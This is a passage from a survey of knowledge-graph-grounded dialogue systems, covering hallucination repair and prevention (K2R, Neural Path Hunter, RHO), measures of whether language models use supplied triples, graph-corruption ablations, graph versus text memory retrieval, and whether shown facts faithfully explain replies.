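Adolphs and colleagues tested K2R on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, with short answers from Wikipedia. A question-answering model supplied the knowledge, and BART, a language model with 400 million parameters trained on the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, wrote the replies. Adolphs and colleagues checked whether each reply contained the supplied answer and whether it contained the correct one.

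| System | Reply contains the supplied answer | Reply contains the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering model alone | not applicable | 46.7% |
| K2R | 76.0% | 39.0% |
| K2R with filter | 96.8% | 46.3% |
| K2R given the correct answers | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| K2R given the correct answers, with filter | 95.5% | 95.5% |

K2R's replies contained the predicted knowledge 76% of the time but the correct answer only 39% of the time. The first figure includes replies that repeat a wrong prediction, so a system needs accurate knowledge as well as a model that uses it when writing the reply.

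Most of K2R's errors came from the question-answering model that supplied its knowledge. That model answered about 53 of every 100 questions wrongly. K2R's replies lacked the correct answer for 61 of every 100, so the response model accounted for only about 8 more.

The filter corrected most of the errors that came from the response model. It considered 30 possible replies instead of 3 and chose the highest-ranked one that contained the supplied answer, if there was one. This raised the share of replies that used the supplied answer by 20.8 percentage points. The rate of correct answers rose by only 7.3 points, to just below that of the question-answering model, because the filter couldn't correct that model's wrong predictions.

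Ratings of how knowledgeable a system seems are a poor substitute for checking its answers. In direct comparisons, human judges found K2R more knowledgeable than the question-answering model 66.1% of the time, although K2R's replies were correct no more often. Most of the judges said they preferred K2R's longer and more detailed answers.

K2R reduced unsupported statements in ordinary conversation. Expert judges examined replies to 100 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia and found such statements in 7% of K2R's replies, compared with 16% for a similar system that retrieved text and replied in one step. But they found 53% of K2R's replies engaging, compared with 66% for the other system.

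Adolphs and colleagues also built a version that lets a designer choose how closely the reply should follow the knowledge. During training, they sometimes replaced the correct knowledge with random text, and gave the response model a score from 0 to 10 for how likely the knowledge was to be correct. After training, raising the score from 0 to 10 increased the overlap between reply and knowledge from 37.9 to 66.8 out of 100. A low score would suit a source with many errors, such as an automatically extracted graph.

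### Two kinds of hallucination

Researchers call an unsupported statement in a reply a hallucination. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds, based on the part of the graph within a few edges of an entity in the conversation.

An extrinsic hallucination introduces something that matches no triple in that part of the graph, such as a claim that Tannock also directed *The Salt Road*, a film that appears nowhere in the graph. An intrinsic hallucination uses entities that are in the graph but connects them wrongly, such as a claim that Tannock starred in *Nine Winters*.

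An extrinsic hallucination can be true. *The Salt Road*, for example, could be a real film of Tannock's that is missing from the graph. People often add such facts in conversation. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of the replies people wrote for OpenDialKG mentioned entities that neither the conversation nor the neighbouring facts supported. A model trained to imitate those replies learns to add facts too, but its additions are less likely to be true than a person's.

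To see how often this happens, Dziri and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on OpenDialKG and had people judge 1,500 of its replies. About 21% of replies contained a hallucination when the model always took the most probable next word, compared with about 40% when it chose at random from the 20 most probable words, weighted by probability. The random method also produced fewer generic replies (4.7% instead of 9.7%), so making replies more varied may also make them less reliable. Extrinsic hallucinations were far more common than intrinsic ones under every word-selection method tested.

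The most common errors are also hard to spot. In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) divided the two kinds of hallucination into eight and asked people to classify 800 replies from a similar model. The largest group was extrinsic hallucinations in which the wrong entity resembled the right one, such as another film of the same type. When the model generated the most probable word at each step, these made up about half of all hallucinations. Some other errors came from entities hallucinated earlier in the conversation.

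### Repairing a reply after writing it

Neural Path Hunter corrects a reply that another system has already written. If the reply claims that Tannock also directed *The Salt Road*, the repair goes as follows:

1. A program called the critic examines every word and flags "The Salt Road" as unsupported.
2. The system blanks out the title. A language model uses the rest of the reply, the conversation and the supplied triples to produce a vector for the missing entity.
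3. A second language model turns this vector into a query. If the system has already filled another blank in the same reply, the query takes that entity into account.
4. The system compares the query with the triples nearby in the graph, and inserts the entity from the best match, *Nine Winters*.

In one real example, a GPT-2 model's reply wrongly listed *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* as books by Roald Dahl. Neural Path Hunter replaced these titles with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

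Dziri and colleagues had no labelled errors for training the critic, so they made some by altering correct replies. In some replies, they replaced entities with others of the same type from outside the relevant part of the graph, which imitates extrinsic hallucination. In others, they swapped the subject and object of a triple, so that a book was said to have written its author. Das and colleagues argue that such simple changes may not train a critic to detect the subtler errors that models make.

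The main automatic measure was FeQA, which turns statements in a reply into questions and checks whether the conversation and the graph give the same answers. Neural Path Hunter raised the scores of all three systems whose replies it repaired, by about 20% on average. The gain was smallest for the best of the three, the GPT-2 model trained on OpenDialKG, whose score rose from 26.54 to 28.98. Replies written by people scored 33.34.

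Dziri and colleagues also had people judge 200 of that model's replies that the critic had flagged. Before repair, 97.5% contained a hallucination, so the critic's flags were almost always correct. After repair, 56.5% still contained one. The share of fluent replies fell from 92.5% to 88.5%.

Those figures leave out the errors the critic missed. In a separate test on 500 replies, the critic found 61% of the text that people had marked as hallucinated. If it catches 61% of errors and the repair removes 42% of those, the whole process removes only about a quarter of all errors.

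When the system blanked out every entity instead of only the suspicious ones, the FeQA score fell to 18.23, well below the score without any repair, because the system replaced correct names with wrong ones. The method also changes only entities. If the original reply had called *The Salt Road* Tannock's first film, replacing that title with *Nine Winters* would leave a false statement about the order of her films.

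### Preventing errors with RHO

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RHO (ρ)*, tried to prevent hallucinations instead of repairing them. RHO puts the supplied triples in the input as text, and also adds information from the graph to the vectors of words that refer to an entity or relation in it. The vector for such a word is the sum of three parts:

word vector + local vector + global vector

The local vector represents the entity or relation itself. RHO gets it from TransE, which CCM also used. The global vector is a weighted average of all the supplied triples, with higher weights for those most relevant to the word. In the Tannock example, the words "The Paper Lighthouse" would receive the film's local vector and a global vector in which the triple naming its director might have the most weight.

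RHO then generates several replies and chooses between them. For each reply, a second model estimates how likely someone would be to follow the supplied path through the graph, given the conversation and that reply. In the example, the path leads from *The Paper Lighthouse* to Tannock to *Nine Winters*, so a reply about *Nine Winters* should score higher than one about *The Salt Road*. This step can't help if every reply contains an error.

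Ji and colleagues compared RHO with Neural Path Hunter (NPH in the table) on OpenDialKG.

| System | FeQA | Replies judged faithful | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with NPH | 40.83 | 72.67% | 10.41 |
| BART with NPH | 42.41 | 75.00% | 15.53 |
| RHO without the final choice | 45.96 | 80.67% | 20.63 |
| RHO | 47.99 | 81.67% | 19.11 |

RHO is based on BART, so comparing it with BART with NPH is fairer than comparing it with GPT-2 with NPH, the comparison Ji and colleagues emphasise. RHO's FeQA score was 13% higher than that of BART with NPH and 17.54% higher than that of GPT-2 with NPH. People judged 81.67% of RHO's replies faithful to the conversation and the triples, compared with 75.00% for BART with NPH. Most of this gain came from the added vectors, since choosing between candidates contributed only one percentage point.

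The final choice also lowered BLEU-4 slightly. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the human-written reference replies, many of which contain unsupported facts, so a system that keeps strictly to the supplied triples will match them less closely. In a few cases, RHO's focus on accuracy also led to replies that had little to do with the user's last message.

FeQA scores from the two studies can't be compared directly. Ji and colleagues obtained 40.83 for GPT-2 with NPH, whereas Dziri and colleagues had reported 28.98. The two studies also define hallucination differently. For Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the conversation or the supplied facts, and an extrinsic one can't be checked against them.

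### When a language model ignores the facts

Large language models write much more fluently than these systems, but they also have far more knowledge of their own to draw on. In one case from Sheikhi and colleagues, a model that reasons in writing before it answers assumed while preparing its reply that Julia Roberts was Tom Hanks's wife, which is false and wasn't in the supplied triples. An intermediate step like K2R's therefore doesn't by itself keep a model to the facts.

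Sheikhi and colleagues measured this detachment on about 37,000 turns from OpenDialKG. They gave each model the conversation and the correct triples, so bad retrieval couldn't explain a failure to use the right fact. They tested Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models, each at about 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The LLM Knowledge Attachment Test (LLM-KAT) checks whether a reply used its triple by hiding one item and turning the rest into a question. For (*Nine Winters*, directed_by, Mirela Tannock), the question would be which words in the reply fill X in (*Nine Winters*, directed_by, X). DeepSeek-R1-32B extracted the answer from the reply or marked it as missing.

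The score is F1, which here measures how many words the extracted answer shares with the hidden item. If the reply contains only "Tannock", the extracted word is correct but only half of the full name is present, so F1 is 2 × (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

Sheikhi and colleagues then tried to reduce detachment by hiding the names. Another language model, QwQ-32B, replaced each name in the conversation and the triples, including informal names such as "RDJ" for Robert Downey Jr., with a label such as Person1 or Film1. A model can't use what it has learned about Tom Hanks if he appears only as Person1, so it has to rely on the triples. The idea is related to methods for handling unfamiliar entities.

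| Model | F1 with names | F1 with labels | Naturalness with names | Naturalness with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 76.04 | 76.37 | 92.36 | 88.89 |
| Qwen-7B | 82.38 | 83.86 | 92.89 | 90.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 84.84 | 89.19 | 93.71 | 91.50 |
| Qwen-14B | 83.87 | 88.91 | 93.01 | 93.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 85.56 | 89.75 | 94.83 | 92.90 |
| Qwen-32B | 86.57 | 90.14 | 89.90 | 88.54 |

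Labels improved the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models' results by 3.6 to 5.0 points but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1-7B's. This may be because a small model has trouble keeping track of several similar labels, which could cancel out the benefit of hiding the names.

Some of the gain may also come from the scoring. A reply that shortens "Robert Downey Jr." to "Downey" gets an F1 of 0.5 even though it uses the right fact. A label has no shorter form, so a model that uses the right one gets full marks. Comparing the two conditions after restoring the names, and accepting common short forms, would show how much of the gain comes from the scoring.

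For the smallest DeepSeek model, clearer instructions worked better than replacing names with labels. A more detailed prompt, telling the model not to infer anything beyond the triples, raised its F1 from 76.04 to 79.11 with the names left in. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the detailed prompt added 2.2 points and labels added 4.35. The prompt is worth trying first because it takes almost no extra time, whereas hiding the names took about 12 hours on four graphics processors, compared with just over two hours for writing the replies.

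### The cost in naturalness

Replacing names with labels such as Person1 and Film1 lowered the naturalness score for five of the six models, by 1.4 to 3.5 points out of 100, and raised it by 0.4 for Qwen-14B. Sheikhi and colleagues expected some loss, because hiding the names restricts what the model can write, and the score comes from another language model, which may favour unrestricted text. Sentences with labels also read oddly, so if the replies still contained them when they were scored, putting the names back might recover some of the loss.

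The labels may also have a more lasting drawback, because they hide useful knowledge as well as distracting knowledge. The label Film1 doesn't show whether the user is talking about a children's cartoon or a war film. Unless a triple or the conversation makes this clear, the model's reply could be accurate but have the wrong tone.

The loss was smaller in larger DeepSeek models, falling from 3.5 points for the smallest to 1.9 for the largest. DeepSeek-R1-32B compared pairs of replies from the three DeepSeek models and chose the version with labels somewhat more often than the version with names, although between 22% and 39% of comparisons were ties. Coherence, which measures how well a reply fits the conversation, fell by less than one point for every model.

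### Why the choice of metric matters

LLM-KAT was meant to improve on KQA, a similar question-answering check that Kang and colleagues introduced for SURGE. KQA accepts any suitable answer from the graph because several replies may be correct. For example, a user who asks for a book by a certain author would be happy with any of that author's books.

Its weakness is that the program extracting the answer always returns one, even when the text doesn't contain it. Sheikhi and colleagues showed this with 20,000 artificial cases in which the text included the right name but didn't answer the question. For example, the question was who wrote *Game of Thrones*, and the text included only the statement that George R.R. Martin was not in the database. KQA extracted an answer in every case, while LLM-KAT did so in 21% and correctly reported that there was no answer in the other 79%.

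A reply can mention an entity without using the supplied fact. If a system writes "I've never heard of Mirela Tannock" when the triple identifies her as the director of *Nine Winters*, KQA could still find her name and count the reply as a success. KQA scores may therefore overstate how well a system uses its knowledge. LLM-KAT has the same problem to a lesser extent, although the artificial cases don't show how often it occurs in real replies.

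LLM-KAT also tests only the supplied triple. A reply gets full marks if it correctly names Tannock as the director but adds a made-up award for the film. A high score therefore doesn't rule out hallucinations like the false claim about Tom Hanks's wife. A thorough evaluation would use LLM-KAT to check that the fact is present and a separate test to look for unsupported additions.

### How far the detachment results apply

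Sheikhi and colleagues used only OpenDialKG, and detachment could be more or less common when users ask about a company's products or describe a personal problem. Language models also did nearly all the judging. DeepSeek-R1-32B, one of the models under test, extracted the answers for LLM-KAT, and nobody checked how accurately QwQ-32B replaced the names. The tested models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models ignore supplied facts.

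Perfect retrieval was necessary to isolate detachment, but it also favours any method that makes a model keep closer to its triples. In practice, some triples will be wrong or irrelevant. A model that sticks closely to a retrieved review of the other film called *Nine Winters* will describe the wrong film, whereas one that relies on its training might detect the mismatch.

*A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses retrieved text that is irrelevant or contains unneeded details. The method calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, first using the whole conversation and the retrieved text, then using the retrieved text and only the user's latest message. The system subtracts a fraction of the second probability from the first and picks the word with the highest result. This favours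 words that suit the conversation over words that the retrieved text would have prompted anyway.

Suppose a user says they love slow films and then asks to hear more about *Nine Winters*, and the retrieved text covers both its pace and its budget. Given the whole conversation, the model might assign the next word a probability of 0.4 for "budget" and 0.3 for "slow". Given only the latest message, the probabilities might be 0.35 and 0.05. Subtracting the second set in full leaves 0.05 for "budget" and 0.25 for "slow", so the reply discusses the film's pace.

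Yu and colleagues found that the method, which requires no extra training, reduced hallucination in Chinese conversations about films, music and travel without much harm to the replies' other qualities. The fraction shrinks by 70% with each word, because the two calculations become more alike as the reply gets longer. With a fraction of 0.3, "budget" in the example would get 0.295 and "slow" 0.285, so the reply would be about money again. The correction therefore mainly affects how a reply begins, and an unneeded detail can still appear later in the sentence.

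## Testing whether the graph's content improves the reply

Tri-LSTM may have outperformed the version without ConceptNet partly because of its extra parameters rather than ConceptNet's facts. A newer system can likewise improve just because its prompt contains more text. To find out whether the facts improve the replies, researchers need comparisons that change one thing at a time.

### Four comparisons

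| The graph system compared with | If the graph system does better | If both do equally well |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without knowledge | Something in the graph system helps, but it could be the extra parameters or text | The graph system has no advantage on this test |
| The same facts as plain text | Presenting the facts as a graph helps | The facts may help, but the graph format adds nothing |
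| Itself, with a corrupted graph at test time | The trained system depends on whatever the corruption changed | The trained system doesn't need that part of the graph to be correct |
| A copy with a corrupted graph throughout training and testing | Correct facts help | The gain comes from the extra parameters, or from something that survived the corruption |

One test corrupts the graph after the model has been trained on the real one. If the score then falls, the model depends on the graph, but the size of the fall doesn't measure how much the graph helps. Because the model has learned to rely on the graph, a sudden change can push its score below that of a model that never had one. The other test trains the model on a corrupted graph from the start, so it can learn to ignore the graph while keeping the same number of parameters. This comparison is fairer, but the researcher has to train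 the model again.

The result also depends on how the graph is corrupted. Changing a relation could turn (Mirela Tannock, directed, *Nine Winters*) into (Mirela Tannock, born_in, *Nine Winters*). A system that uses the connections but ignores their labels would give the same reply as before. Redirecting the edge to Bergen would also remove the connection between Tannock and *Nine Winters*.

A language model that receives triples in its prompt usually hasn't been trained on the graph, so the fourth comparison doesn't apply. The second comparison is easy to run here, because a designer can write the same triples out as prose.

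### Altering every edge after training

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) ran the third comparison on multiple-choice commonsense questions and on music and film recommendation, but not on dialogue.

Their question-answering models produce two vectors for each possible answer. One comes from the text of the question and answer, and the other from the part of ConceptNet that covers the concepts in them. A small network scores the two vectors together, and the model picks the answer with the highest score. Raman and colleagues trained two such models, RN and MHGRN, on the real graph. They then froze the models, so that no further learning could take place, and tested them on graphs altered in five ways:

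- swapping the relations of randomly chosen pairs of edges
- replacing each relation with the least plausible one for its two items
- redirecting each edge to an item not previously linked to its first item
- deleting all but ten edges
- replacing relations by a learned method

The learned method used reinforcement learning to search for a graph that makes little sense to people but still lets the model predict the correct answers. A program chose among implausible relations and received a higher reward the closer the model's predictions stayed to those answers.

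The share of the graph's gain that survives an alteration is

(accuracy with the altered graph − accuracy without a graph) ÷ (accuracy with the real graph − accuracy without a graph)

On CommonsenseQA, the real graph raised RN's accuracy from 53.41% to 56.87%, a gain of 3.46 points. With the learned replacements, accuracy was 55.21%, or 1.80 points above the model without a graph, so 52% of the gain remained. The table gives the other results for RN. In the last row, Raman and colleagues kept the graph unchanged but replaced the vector made from it with zeros.

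| Graph | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Share of gain left | OpenBookQA accuracy | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.41 | | 62.00 | |
| Real | 56.87 | 100% | 66.80 | 100% |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 0% | 67.00 | 104% |
| Least plausible relations | 53.42 | 0% | 66.80 | 100% |
| Edges redirected | 53.42 | 0% | 66.60 | 96% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.21 | −35% | 66.80 | 100% |
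| Learned replacements | 55.21 | 52% | 67.30 | 110% |
| Vector replaced with zeros | 53.10 | −9% | 64.80 | 58% |

On CommonsenseQA, the trained model depended on the graph's content. Swapping relations removed almost the whole gain, even though it moves only the labels and leaves every connection in place. With the learned replacements, 52% of the gain survived. The program had looked for replacements that preserved the right answers, so the altered graph could still carry information that the model had learned to use. The 52% therefore can't be taken as the share of the gain that was unrelated to the graph. The result does show that the model can benefit from relations that make no sense to a person.

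On OpenBookQA, the same model did as well with ten edges as with the whole of ConceptNet. Replacing the vector with zeros, so that nothing from the graph could reach the network that scores the answers, still left 58% of the gain. That part must have another source, such as a difference in what the text component learned when it trained alongside a graph component. The rest may have come from the vectors for individual concepts, which remain when the edges are deleted. MHGRN showed the same contrast, keeping 56% of its gain on CommonsenseQA with the learned replacements and 93% on OpenBookQA with nearly all the edges deleted.

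Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were made. CommonsenseQA's questions are based on ConceptNet's own concepts and relations, so the graph is likely to contain a link between a question and its answer. CCM's filtered Reddit data had a similar bias, and a graph can look more useful on such data than it would be in ordinary conversation.

Raman and colleagues measured recommendation with AUC, the percentage of the time a system ranks an item the user chose above one they didn't, so guessing scores 50. On the music data, adding the graph raised KGCN's score from 50.75 to 55.99. Redirecting every edge left the score at 55.98, but deleting nearly all of them cut it to 50.96. KGCN seems to have needed edges, even if they led to the wrong entities. A second system, RippleNet, lost about 45% of its gain from the graph when the edges were redirected, so the effect of redirecting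 them depends on the model as well as the data.

Raman and colleagues didn't retrain any model on a corrupted graph, so we can't tell from the CommonsenseQA results how much of the 3.46-point gain came from correct facts. The results are also a poor guide to systems that copy names into their replies, because a multiple-choice test already lists the right answer and the graph only has to help the model choose it. A system that takes the title of Tannock's other film from a triple will give a wrong reply if the triple is wrong. Raman and colleagues also asked people to rate the paths that MHGRN relied on, but those ratings concern explanation, not accuracy.

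### Removing the text from AKGCM

The AKGCM ablation, in which BLEU-4 fell from 30.84 to 0.61 without the text vertices, is another test-time change to a trained system. Liu and colleagues also tested Seq2Seq, which uses no outside knowledge, and it scored 1.59. AKGCM still had its triples, so its lower score makes sense only if it failed because it was running without its usual input.

The ablation shows that AKGCM depended on the text, but it can't show whether the graph's structure helped, because the structure stayed the same. To test the structure, a researcher would keep every sentence and change only the connections. The comparison with BiDAF+G, which scored slightly higher on BLEU-4 without a graph, came close to this. Redirecting AKGCM's edges and retraining it would have been a more direct test, but the study didn't include one.

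Results from other versions of AKGCM support the same conclusion. BLEU-4 fell to 18.41 without the reading-comprehension score, and to 15.12 without the message-match score as well. With both removed, the agent could still move through the graph and reach the sentences, but it chose its moves using only the path-history score, which combines the message with the path so far. About half of the full system's BLEU-4 therefore depended on the two scores that Liu and colleagues added to match the message with the vertices' text.

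### Shuffled graphs and a newer language model

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with Llama-3-8B in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*. They gave the model part of a graph as a series of vectors and asked it how many edges separated two vertices. The answer was always between 1 and 5, so guessing would score 20%. In the shuffled version, the vectors had the same content but were in the wrong order. The table shows the percentage of exact answers from a single training run.

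| Graph | Readable | Shuffled | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (computer science publications) | 34.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Biomedical relations | 57.8 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| GoodReads (books) | 76.6 | 34.2 | 9.8 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 52.0 | 51.3 | 19.5 |

For PubMed, the model needed the vectors but not their order. For the biomedical graph, it hardly needed the vectors, so a developer who saw only the 57.8% score could easily credit the graph by mistake. For the books graph, the 67-point gap between readable and none exaggerates the benefit. The 9.8% score with none is well below chance and probably reflects the loss of an input the model was trained with, as with AKGCM.

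Counting edges has one right answer and is quite unlike conversation. But the same model and method gave very different results across the four graphs, which is a reason not to rely on a test with only one graph.

### When the model already knows the fact

Language models have made it harder to show that a graph improves on supplying no knowledge. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice medical exam questions, using a public medical graph. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four but since superseded, answered 92.7% correctly without retrieval, 91.3% with triples retrieved by similarity, and 92.0% when an agent queried the graph. The weakest, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 71.3%, 69.3% and 72.7% in the same three conditions. With at most 200 questions, these differences between conditions could easily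 be due to chance.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then made up drugs and diseases, so that no model could have learned the facts. The four models scored 21–23% without the graph, no better than guessing among four options, and 98.7–100% with it.

Plain text worked as well as the graph in a further test with 80 questions about 40 invented facts. Accuracy was 20% without a source, and 100% with either the source passage in the prompt or a graph built from the passages. The researchers put the right passage in the prompt, so the test didn't involve finding it. The graph reduced the number of calls to the language model from 80 to 40, because the system extracted each fact once and could then look it up. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that makes the graph database, although their results on public knowledge and plain text don't favour their product.

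Models can also sometimes guess new facts. When asked which of several recently approved drugs treats a condition, the models were right about 84% of the time without retrieval, because the ending of a drug's name often indicates what it does. Researchers therefore can't assume that models don't know a fact just because it is recent, and need to run the no-knowledge comparison on the facts they use.

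### The case for the graph

In conversation, graphs give the best results when they are used as an index to complete text. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long histories of chat sessions. One system indexed each session by its summary, facts and keywords. The other kept a graph with a written description of each person or thing, which it updated as later sessions added information. Both passed the full text of the top five sessions to GPT-4o. Accuracy was 76.0% without the graph and 89.2% with it. On a larger version of the test, accuracy was 63.8% without the graph and 75.4% with it.

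*Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (Sun, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison, using 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. One system stored every turn word for word in a graph, linked to the people and things it mentioned and to the turns before and after it. The other ranked the same turns by similarity to the question. Both retrieved 25 turns and used the same model to answer. The graph system retrieved 84.5% of the necessary evidence, compared with 79.7% for the other, and it kept an advantage when Sun varied the number of turns retrieved from 5 to 50.

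One question was which classes a man called Evan had joined in mid-August. The similarity search missed the relevant turn, and the model answered "winter activities". The graph retrieved that turn and the two after it, and the model correctly answered "Painting classes".

*SGMem* (2025) also found that a graph whose vertices are sentences outperformed text retrieval. Systems that reduced the conversations to entities and relations did poorly on the same questions.

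Graphs also seem to help more when an answer combines several facts. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that graph retrieval worked better for more complex questions, while text retrieval worked better for simple ones, where graphs added redundant information. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, 2025) also found that each method had strengths on different tasks.

In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested systems on 30 questions that need several steps. Text retrieval answered 17 correctly, and the language model alone answered 5. The results for the graph systems leave out the 5 questions that the model answered alone. Agents that explored a graph got 18 to 20 of the remaining 25, so they would still be ahead of text retrieval even if they had failed all 5. Simple graph retrieval got 15, which isn't enough to show an advantage. The agents also had two advantages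 over the text system. They could search repeatedly, while the text system searched once, and their graph started out with the evidence triples that came with the questions.

### The case against the graph

The gain that Hu and colleagues measured may have had little to do with the graph's edges. Their best system matched the question to the entity descriptions and then went straight to the sessions, without following edges between entities. Adding a step to neighbouring entities left recall@5 unchanged at 96.4%. With a simpler way of ranking the sessions, the extra step lowered recall@5 from 95.5% to 86.2%. The gain probably came from combining information from different sessions in one description, and a designer could store such descriptions without a graph.

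The competing index was also weaker than it could have been, because neither system could search the sessions' original text in the final comparison. In an earlier test with smaller models, an index without a graph that included the original text reached a recall@5 of 93.8%, compared with 93.6% for the graph. When GPT-4o received only the index entries instead of whole sessions, the graph did worse, at 69.0% against 75.2%, because the descriptions contained less of what people had said.

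Breaking conversation into triples can lose wording needed to answer a later question. In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) had GPT-4o-mini extract entities and relations from each turn, and answered LongMemEval questions from the resulting graph. A language model judged 45.4% of the answers correct, compared with 53.6% for a system that retrieved the original text. The gap was widest for questions about something the assistant had said earlier, where the graph scored 60.7% and text retrieval scored 91.1%. The graph did better only on questions about time, by 2 questions out of 133. A better extractor might lose less, but it would still have to predict which details people will ask about later.

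Finding more evidence doesn't guarantee better answers. In Sun's comparison, the answers' F1 was 42.1 without the graph and 42.6 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-3.5, which is very old by current standards, wrote the answers, and F1 may have hidden some improvement. Asked how long a couple had been married, one version of the system gave a wrong answer that scored 0.429 because it shared words with the reference. Another version found the right turn in the conversation and correctly answered "5 years", but scored 0.364.

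Graphs also take more work to build and update. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that building one with a language model takes 10 to 20 times the resources of an ordinary text index. Many systems also have to rebuild the whole graph after a small change to the documents. Newer methods make both tasks easier, and one cuts update time by 95%, but a designer still needs some gain in quality to justify the extra work.

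### The missing test in dialogue

LongMemEval and Sun's conversations contain dialogue, but the systems only answer questions about it. Those questions have definite answers, unlike most remarks in conversation.

*G-Long* (2026) comes closer because it measures the replies themselves. On 50 samples of long conversations, its graph memory scored 24.03 on BLEU-1, which counts single words shared with the reference reply. The best competing memory system scored 21.49, and a model with no history scored 19.74. However, the systems differ in more than the graph, and BLEU is a weak measure of whether a reply is good. Sheikhi and colleagues studied language models' replies in OpenDialKG, but they gave every model the correct triple. Their results therefore concern detachment and can't show whether the triple made a reply better than plain text would have.

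None of these studies compares the conversational replies a current language model writes when it is given no facts, triples, the same facts as prose, or corrupted triples, with everything else kept the same. Such a test would take fairly little compute, since it needs no training. People could rate the replies without knowing which version produced them, and check the facts separately. A second test could compare a walk through an augmented graph with a text search over the same sentences, passing the same number of sentences to the model in both cases. Both tests should include films or people that the model can't describe without help. Otherwise, the version with no facts may do well because the model learned those facts in training.

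## Testing whether the explanation is true and useful

A knowledge graph can improve a system's replies overall even if the fact shown beside a particular reply did not affect that reply. To test the fact as an explanation, a researcher has to find out whether the reply depended on it. Finding out whether seeing the fact helps the user requires a separate test with people.

### What a system can show

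| What the user sees | What it could explain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as (Mirela Tannock, directed, *Nine Winters*) | Which knowledge the reply generator received | Whether the generator used it |
| A path from *The Paper Lighthouse* through Tannock to a review | How the selector reached the review | Why the reply has its particular wording |
| Attention weights, such as 0.7 for one triple | How much each triple contributed to a weighted average | Whether other weights would have changed the reply |
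| A written reason, such as "You liked her first film" | Any part of the process, in principle | Whether it describes what the model did |

In AKGCM, the path accurately records the agent's moves. But the generator receives only the last vertex, so the earlier steps can affect the wording only by leading to that vertex. The path also omits the scores the agent used to choose between edges.

DialKG Walker's paths are incomplete in a similar way. If Tannock had directed two other films, both would get the same relation score, and the system would choose between them using only their vectors. The path would explain why the system chose one of her films, but not why it chose that film over the other.

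Attention weights explain more or less depending on where the model uses them. CCM's first set of weights depends only on the triples, so it can't explain why two messages containing the same word got different replies. Its later weights are closer to an explanation, because they set the probability of copying a particular entity into the reply. When CCM writes an ordinary word, the triples influence that word only through averages, and a large weight doesn't prove that the triple affected the choice.

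### The evidence behind the early claims

Liu and colleagues named explainability as one of AKGCM's main contributions but gave only one paragraph of evidence for it. They inspected the paths the system had followed to try to work out what it had learned. They found that it visited different types of vertices in different contexts. For example, it chose comments when a message began with "what do you think".

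That pattern is sensible, but Liu and colleagues gave no counts. Comments are also common in the film data, so the pattern means little unless we know how often AKGCM chose them after other messages. They also did not alter a path to see whether the reply changed.

AKGCM's explanations are better in one respect than this evidence suggests. Liu and colleagues noticed that many of its replies, like those in its training data, simply copied the selected text. A user can compare such a reply with the selected text and see where the wording came from, which they can't do when a language model rephrases its sources freely.

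For OpenDialKG, by contrast, Moon and colleagues asked raters which paths would continue a dialogue most naturally. DialKG Walker led the sequence model by 7.1 percentage points on the raters' first choices, but by only 3.2 points (76.3% against 73.1%) when any of their three choices counted.

These ratings measure plausibility, so a path drawn at random would score just as well if it happened to suit the conversation. The study also covered only selection, which left no wording for the paths to explain.

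### Ratings of the paths behind correct answers

Raman and colleagues asked people to judge individual paths, for multiple-choice questions rather than dialogue. From each of two datasets, they took 30 questions that the MHGRN model had answered correctly. For every answer option, they retrieved the path the model gave the most attention. Three people then rated each path for readability (whether it made sense) and usability (whether it was relevant to the question and that answer). Raman and colleagues repeated this with the graph in which a program had replaced the relations with implausible ones.

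| Graph | CommonsenseQA: readability | CommonsenseQA: usability | OpenBookQA: readability | OpenBookQA: usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Altered | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, so even the real graph's paths did badly. On CommonsenseQA, people found the altered graph's paths about as readable as the real ones and slightly more usable. The difference in usability is probably noise, because the sample was small and the raters agreed only slightly more often than chance (their kappa was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

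In one question, James didn't want to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. The real graph's path linked "print" to "handwritten" as an antonym, which makes sense. The altered graph linked the same two words by the relation NotDesires, and the raters gave that path zero on both measures.

The usability scores may underrate the model. The raters saw a path for each answer option, including the wrong ones, and a graph may well contain no relevant path from a question to a wrong answer. Scores for the correct options alone would be more informative.

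Low ratings also don't prove that the paths were unfaithful. A path that makes no sense to people could still accurately describe a connection the model relied on. The accuracy tests are stronger evidence against the OpenBookQA paths. MHGRN did almost as well after Raman and colleagues deleted all but ten edges, so few of its correct answers can have depended on the paths that people rated.

### Changing the cited fact

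A more direct test changes the fact that the system cites and checks whether the reply follows.

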